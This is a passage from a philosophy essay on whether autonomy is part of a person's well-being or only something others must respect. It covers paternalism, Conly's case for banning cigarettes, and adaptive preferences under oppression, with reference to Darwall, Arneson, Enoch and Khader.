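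Multiplying her enjoyment by the excellence of the music can give the opposite result. If she would enjoy Tokyo Jetz at 9 and Yo-Yo Ma at 6, and the excellence of their music is 4 and 8, the scores are:

Tokyo Jetz: 9 × 4 = 36
Yo-Yo Ma: 6 × 8 = 48

An aunt who accepts this formula will take her niece to the cello concert for the niece's sake, even though its extra excellence doesn't move the girl. That seems to serve the aunt's taste rather than benefit the niece.

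Woodard replied by giving enjoyment more weight, which we could do by squaring it. Tokyo Jetz then scores 324 and Yo-Yo Ma 288. But if Tokyo Jetz's music rates only 3 for excellence, her score falls to 243, below Yo-Yo Ma's. As long as excellence can add to the benefit of what a person enjoys, the less enjoyable of two concerts will sometimes count as the better present.

Heathwood thinks such theories violate what he calls the greater resonance constraint. Under this constraint, one situation can benefit a person more than another only if she likes or wants something in it more strongly, or gets more of what she likes or wants. He applies it even to immoral pleasures. If the niece would most love to see a cockfight, he thinks the cockfight would give her a better night than the cello, though not a morally better one.

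The principle would also rule out autonomy as a separate benefit, since a woman with more control over her life would be no better off unless she got more of what she wanted or liked. But anyone who thinks that Anna's real life is better for her than Bea's identical-seeming life on the experience machine has to reject the principle. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied if its object is real or the person believes that it is. By that standard Bea's desires are as well satisfied as Anna's, so Anna can't be better off. One can still accept his verdict about the concert without accepting the principle. The niece's night is about music, and music that doesn't move her seems to do her little good, but other things might benefit her without moving her.

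A simple way to avoid most of the problem is to ask the niece. If she asks for Yo-Yo Ma because she wants to find out what her cello-playing friends hear in him, a hedonist should still prefer Tokyo Jetz, unless the pleasure of getting her choice makes up for her enjoying the concert less. Someone who thinks her well-being depends on autonomy, or on what she accepts as good, has a reason to buy the tickets she asked for.

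### Respect instead of benefit

Many people who object to the harbour master's ban would still object if he could prove that Paul was better off for it, because they think the decision was Paul's to make. Stephen Darwall develops this thought by distinguishing care from respect. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he explains a person's good as what we should want for her if we care about her. We respect her when we recognise her authority over certain decisions, whether or not she makes them well. Parents who make a five-year-old eat her vegetables act out of care and don't wrong her. If they do the same when she is forty, they may care just as much, but they fail to respect her.

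Darwall argues in later work that paternalism is wrong mainly because of this failure of respect, not because the helper may have misjudged what is good for the other person. His argument allows that autonomy is also good for people, but it is compatible with the rival view that autonomy is no part of a person's good and is only something that others must respect. A hedonist who accepts this view can say that the ban makes Paul better off but that the harbour master still had no right to impose it.

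As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant holds that we owe people respect because they can govern themselves by principles they give themselves. This capacity doesn't depend on anything particular about a person, so we owe the same respect to everyone who has it. Someone who makes bad decisions still has a claim to decide about their own life.

Cholbi (2016) defends a related view, on which paternalism is wrong because it fails to respect a person's rational will. On this view, the harbour master may show Paul the weather records and argue with him all afternoon, because rational persuasion works through Paul's own judgement, while a ban bypasses it. But Cholbi thinks it would be remarkable if paternalism were wrong even when it could bring enormous benefits. If he is right, respect doesn't always rule out paternalism either, and we still have to weigh it against benefits.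 We would then be weighing what we owe Paul against what is good for him, rather than one part of his good against another.

### Cases that separate the two views

The two views often agree about what to do, so we need cases where they differ. Suppose a storm wrecks Paul's boat the night before he sails. If autonomy is part of his good, the storm could harm him as much as the ban would have. If autonomy is only something others must respect, nobody has wronged him, and he has lost only his boat and any pleasure sailing would have given him. Many people will think the storm was bad for Paul even if he soon cheers up, but they may be thinking of his failed project rather than his lost control.

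The views are easier to tell apart when the person consents. If the woman who would gladly let her sister make all her decisions does so, the sister has her permission and isn't disrespecting her. If the woman still loses something, however happy she is, what she loses must be part of her own good.

We can also test this with a choice about one's own life that nobody is trying to override. Say a translator has two job offers with the same pay, and she would enjoy both equally. In one she would choose her own texts and set her own hours, while in the other a manager would decide everything. Neither employer would wrong her, since she would be free to refuse. If she has a reason to take the first job for her own sake, then autonomy benefits her and is not merely something that others owe her. A hedonist will suspect, as with Hana's two lives, that we still expect her to enjoy the first job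 more.

Cases of trivial interference support the respect view. Suppose a waiter decides that the soup Paul ordered is too salty for a man of his age, and brings him fish instead. Paul enjoys the fish more than he would have enjoyed the soup, and he has almost as much control over his life as before. Yet he has a real complaint against the waiter, and a loss of well-being can't explain it, because Paul is probably better off.

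The translator's case suggests that autonomy is part of a person's good, and the waiter's suggests that others must also respect it. Both can be true, but someone who accepts both must again avoid counting autonomy twice. One reason against the ban is that it lowers Paul's well-being by reducing his control. A separate reason is that the harbour master lacks the authority to impose it.

### Banning cigarettes

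Sarah Conly thinks philosophers have greatly overrated the objection to overriding people's choices. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she defends coercive paternalism, including a ban on cigarettes. She draws on psychological research showing that we reason badly about how to get what we want. We expect to be luckier than other people and give too little weight to the distant future. So a smoker who wants a long and healthy life may keep smoking, even though it will probably prevent that. Conly would use coercion only to help people achieve their own long-term aims, and only when it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it is the most efficient method available. She prefers open bans to nudges, which she considers manipulative and often too weak.

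Conly's argument is hard to answer with the endorsement constraint, because the smoker herself accepts that a long and healthy life is good. The ban gives her more of what she values by taking away a choice that works against it. Conly's argument is easier to answer by pointing to smokers who know the risks and would rather smoke.

*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson 1980) defends Mill's principle against philosophers who had softened it, including Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg. Feinberg thought the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when it needs to stop them briefly to find out whether it is. Mill gave a similar case, in which an official may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him does not go against his will.

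The difficulty is deciding what makes a choice voluntary. If a voluntary choice must be calm, informed and unbiased, hardly any foolish choice will qualify, and the state may step in whenever people act against their own interests. Arneson objects that this confuses voluntary choices with rational ones. An impulsive act can express a person's settled character as truly as a careful one. Conly and the young Arneson could agree on all the facts about bias and still disagree about the smoker. Conly thinks bias gives others a reason to correct the smoker's choice, while Arneson thinks a biased choice can still be the smoker's own, and that Mill's principle then protects it.

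Suppose a ban would make 80 of every 100 smokers better off by 2 points each, because they had been trying to quit, and the other 20 worse off by 3 points each, because they had chosen to smoke knowing the risks. The net gain is 160 − 60 = 100 points. Conly can support the ban by her own standards, provided no other method works better. Mill's defender will answer that the benefit to the 80 does not justify overriding the other 20, since their smoking harms nobody else and the decision was theirs to make.

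Arneson later became much more sympathetic to paternalism and attacked the endorsement constraint. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he questions why Feinberg's opposition to paternalism covers only the criminal law, given that taxes can also force people to change what they do. Feinberg replied that punishment and public condemnation are so much more coercive than a tax that they differ from it in kind. That seems true for a smoker who can afford the tax, since she can keep smoking at a higher price. But a smoker with very little money may have to stop, just as she would under a ban.

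## When a person's preferences have been shaped by others or by hardship

A smoker who can't afford the tax may give up cigarettes and, a few years later, say she never liked them much. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it by adjusting to a lack of options. The standard illustration comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

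In one of Amartya Sen's more troubling examples, someone who has been poor all her life may learn to want very little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so she tells a visitor she is content. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a young woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Custom encourages this, but she also prefers it.

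If a woman has adapted her wishes to the only life open to her and is happy, hedonism implies that she is doing well. A simple desire theory implies the same, because she has what she wants. Someone who thinks autonomy also benefits a person can say that she lacks it, because she never had an adequate range of options and so was not directing her life when she adapted her wishes.

But hunger also hurts, and malnutrition shortens lives. A hedonist can therefore say that the woman would have far more pleasure if she ate properly, and that people who say they are content may not be. To test whether a lack of autonomy is a further loss, suppose that Sunita is healthy, well fed and cheerful. Nobody let her go to school, and she has never thought about any life except keeping house for her brothers. Many people will think that she is missing something, but some of what she lacks is knowledge and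 achievement. We can be no more confident that autonomy alone would make her better off than we could about Hana in her remote valley.

### Making the best of bad options

People who choose under hardship don't always have adaptive preferences. Enoch imagines a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, but discovers that she isn't talented enough and becomes a philosopher. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, she can choose philosophy over law without changing her ranking. Her preference has adapted only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

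It matters whether people living under oppression have adaptive preferences or are just choosing the best option they have. Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not forcibly stop it, because the women took part voluntarily. As Enoch points out, a woman who becomes a man's third wife may prefer this only to staying single in a community that has no place for unmarried women. Forbidding the marriage would then take away her best option. But if she would choose it even over an equal marriage in a more equal society, her preference may be adaptive. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which is true, and finding out may require questions that nobody has a right to ask.

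Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are usually irrational in one respect. The would-be composer changes her mind because the change makes her life easier, not because she has learned anything about music or philosophy. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay you to believe it. But the change may still be wise overall, since longing for the impossible is miserable. He also argues that this kind of irrationality doesn't make a preference any less her own.

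Inner conflict doesn't explain what is wrong either, because the woman who goes hungry may wholeheartedly approve of her preference. On the hierarchical account, she would then be fully autonomous, but Enoch thinks such complete acceptance makes her less autonomous.

He himself holds that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice helped cause them, and that this affects how much they contribute to a person's well-being. This is plausible for the composer, because her lack of talent is not an injustice. But suppose that two women want equally little from life, one because the men of her village kept girls out of school and the other because floods destroyed the only school. The men wronged the first woman, but it is hard to see why her contentment should therefore benefit her less than the second woman's benefits her. The same doubt arose about Owen and his cousin.

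### Is it insulting to say that people lack autonomy?

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader argues that we should not call oppressed people less autonomous. She describes a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. The girl may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that she would lose too much by refusing. If outsiders decide that she isn't autonomous, they have little reason to ask why she is leaving school, and they may feel entitled to overrule her.

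Khader also asks why we should say a girl lacks autonomy because she has absorbed the idea that women shouldn't earn money, when we don't say this about a boy who has absorbed the idea that he must earn it. Some feminist philosophers, including Patricia Hill Collins and Uma Narayan, hold that oppression can make people especially skilled at understanding the social world and asserting themselves in it.

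Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, suggests that we need a theory of the good to identify adaptive preferences. Her later book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* discusses, gives a definition with three parts:

1. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing.
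3. She might give it up if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

On this definition, we can say that going hungry is bad for the woman without denying that the choice is hers. It also excludes the composer, who can flourish as a philosopher.

The reviewer objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what is respectful or useful to say. People may lack autonomy even if telling them so does harm. That is a fair objection, but Khader is worried about what outsiders will do with the judgement that someone lacks autonomy. We can meet much of that worry by separating the capacity for autonomy from the conditions for exercising it. Saying that Leila, the political prisoner, can't direct her life from a cell doesn't insult her. The girl has few good options but is perfectly able to choose among them, and we have to respect her choice because she can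 make it.

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more broadly. He argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we should tell them from the bad ones by asking how the person herself appraises them on reflection. This test works well for a composer who is glad to have become a philosopher, but less well for the woman who goes hungry, since she may reflect and still approve of her preference. Bruckner admits that not just any reflection will do, but he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

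### Adjusting to disability and age

People also adjust to illness and disability. Peter Railton discusses patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. According to Enoch, patients with permanent colostomies are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients with temporary ones, yet they would still prefer to live without one. Their feelings have adapted without their preferences changing. We have no reason to discount their happiness, but it gives us no reason to think they wouldn't benefit from a cure.

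Sometimes the preference changes too. Suppose a climber's knees give out at seventy and he takes up birdwatching. Five years later, he wouldn't go back to climbing even if a surgeon offered him new knees. Like the fox, he came to prefer something else after losing an option, but his preference seems sound. He knows what climbing is like, he can say what he enjoys about birds, and he could have taken up many other things. Sunita, by contrast, has never tried anything but housekeeping. A theory that counts autonomy as part of well-being can explain the difference, because the climber still has an adequate range of options and she never did.

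People become attached to the lives they have, so the climber's being glad of his new life doesn't show that it is better for him than the life he would otherwise have had. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, raises a puzzle about relying on this kind of gladness. Someone who stays in to work on a paper because she will later be glad she did seems to reason well. Parents could use the same reasoning to leave their baby's deafness uncured, since their child, as a deaf adult, will very likely be glad that they did. Many people find this second argument much less convincing. One reason may be that a child whose parents chose the cure would probably be glad of that as well.

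Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, looks at the options a person has rather than the one she ends up preferring. This lets us criticise Sunita's circumstances without criticising her. Terlazzo also thinks that whether an adaptive preference is bad for the person who has it can depend on when we ask. Once an experience has changed what a person wants, getting what she now wants may be better for her than any alternative. Before the change, a different experience might have been better for her. So keeping house may be the best life for Sunita at fifty, even if school would have been much better for her at ten.

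### The monk who knows no other life

A person can lack options without being poor or oppressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest possible age and has led a very sheltered life. He can remain a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other two lives would be like. He gets what he wants for his life as a whole, but he might have been better off outside the monastery.

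Desire theorists can reply that the monk benefits from getting what he would want if he were fully informed. But as the encyclopedia points out, a desire theory should require that a person actually has the desire. Even if the monk would want to be a gardener if he knew more, he doesn't want it now, so making him one today would satisfy no desire of his. Anyone who says it would still benefit him has in effect adopted an objective list theory, and is using informed desires only to find out what is on the list.

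Someone who counts autonomy as part of well-being can say that the monk has three options but understands only one of them. This doesn't mean he should leave. A month in the kitchen and another in the garden would put him in a better position to choose, and if he then went back to the monastery, his life there would be more his own.

### Giving people easy aims

People can also shape desires deliberately. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Going without it is very painful, but the drug is always plentiful and free. If each satisfied desire adds one point to a person's well-being, a year of addiction adds 365 points, yet hardly anyone would think the addict has gained. A desire theorist can reply that desires about one's life as a whole take priority, and most people don't want to be addicts.

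This answer fails if we can change those desires as well. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from Arneson about a happily married philosopher who loves his friends and his mountain bike. A pill would make him want only to read about science. He would leave his husband, his friends and his career, but he would be happier and satisfy more of his desires, including those about his life as a whole. Unlike someone on the experience machine, he would have no false beliefs about his situation.

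If achieving our aims is what matters, others could benefit us by giving us easy ones. Suppose Carla has ten aims and achieves six of them. A pill that left her wanting only to see green grass would raise her success rate from 60 to 100 per cent. Parents could do much the same by teaching a child to want only what their village could easily supply.

According to the essay, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. The philosopher wants to stay with his husband, and he will have the desires that would make him glad of the pill only if he takes it. If he refuses, he therefore neglects nothing he cares about now or will care about later.

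That seems right about the pill, but the principle also has the awkward implication that if the monk learned to love gardening, his new satisfaction would count for nothing, except to the extent that it served something he already wanted, such as an interesting life. The essay considers a compromise in which new satisfactions count but must be large enough to justify overriding old attachments. It favors the stricter principle on the grounds that the compromise still imposes too much on people.

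### Happiness, and independence

Saying that happiness matters instead doesn't help, because we could also make people ecstatic about green grass, as Ngo's reader replied. We might hope to prevent both tricks by requiring that people form their aims free of anyone else's control. Here is how different theories judge the two cases.

| Theory | Someone plants an easy aim | Someone makes a person easy to please |
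|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A benefit only if she enjoys achieving it | A benefit |
| Simple desire theory | A benefit once she achieves it | A benefit if she wants the pleasure |
| Pleasure and independent self-direction, added together | No gain in autonomy | A gain in pleasure |
| Sumner's view that happiness must be autonomous | No clear benefit | No clear benefit |

Requiring a person's aims to be independent solves the problem of easy aims. If somebody chose a woman's aims to match what was available, she isn't directing her own life when she achieves them. But her pleasure still counts towards her well-being, unless we follow Sumner and require pleasure to be autonomous too, which brings back the problem of the contented cult member.

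We may not need to block the second trick completely. If doctors could safely give a newborn a cheerful temperament, most parents would think this good for her, even though she had no say in it. The problem with the life of the woman who is ecstatic about grass seems to be that it contains almost nothing else. A theory that adds autonomy to pleasure can explain that and still count her pleasure as good for her.

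What independence requires is also hard to say, because everyone's aims come partly from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers require people to be free of external constraint when they form their desires and plans. Critics reply that such a strict condition could limit autonomy to ways of life that the theorist approves of. A weaker condition would require that nobody bypassed a person's judgement in shaping her aims, and that she can still learn about alternatives and change her mind. Most parents who teach a child to love the piano would meet this condition, but Owen's father would not.

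Even the weaker condition doesn't cover every case. If the philosopher swallows the pill by accident, nobody has manipulated him. Arneson observes that if his old and new desires were too different to compare, a friend should be neither glad nor sad for his sake, which is hard to accept. If he takes the pill freely, knowing what it will do, his new aims come from his own decision. Someone who values autonomy can then object only if the pill leaves the philosopher less able to run his life.

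### What a helper can do

A helper who suspects that a preference is adaptive can usually begin by adding options. Khader thinks it may make sense to take away a girl's option of marrying early only if she gets a realistic alternative that she herself recognises as an opportunity. If a charity pays for her schooling but there are no jobs for her afterwards, she may be worse off than if she had married.

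According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader warns helpers against three mistakes. They can assume that people wholeheartedly prefer what they have merely settled for. They can overlook the trade-offs people face, as when a woman risks HIV because refusing sex with her husband could mean losing his income and her physical safety. They can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Helpers can avoid all three more easily if they ask the people concerned what they want and what prevents them from getting it.

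New options can also do harm. Khader discusses women whose husbands become more violent when the women start to earn money, and she concludes that income empowers people only if it helps them flourish. The reviewer agrees, but thinks women's incomes should be raised and domestic violence reduced at the same time.

Suppose a helper offers Sunita an evening class, makes sure her brothers won't punish her for going, and introduces her to women who have taken it. If she loves it and no longer wants to spend all her time keeping house, her old preference probably depended on having no alternative. This doesn't prove that the class is better for her, since her new friends are shaping her preferences too, but she can now compare the two lives from experience.

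If she attends for a few months and decides she would rather be at home, the helper has much better, though not conclusive, evidence that this is what she values. She may prefer home because the housework suits her, or because fifty years of it have left her too unsure of herself to enjoy learning. Offering her more options may not show which, because she would judge them with the outlook those years gave her. The helper can accept her decision and still pay for her niece to go to school.
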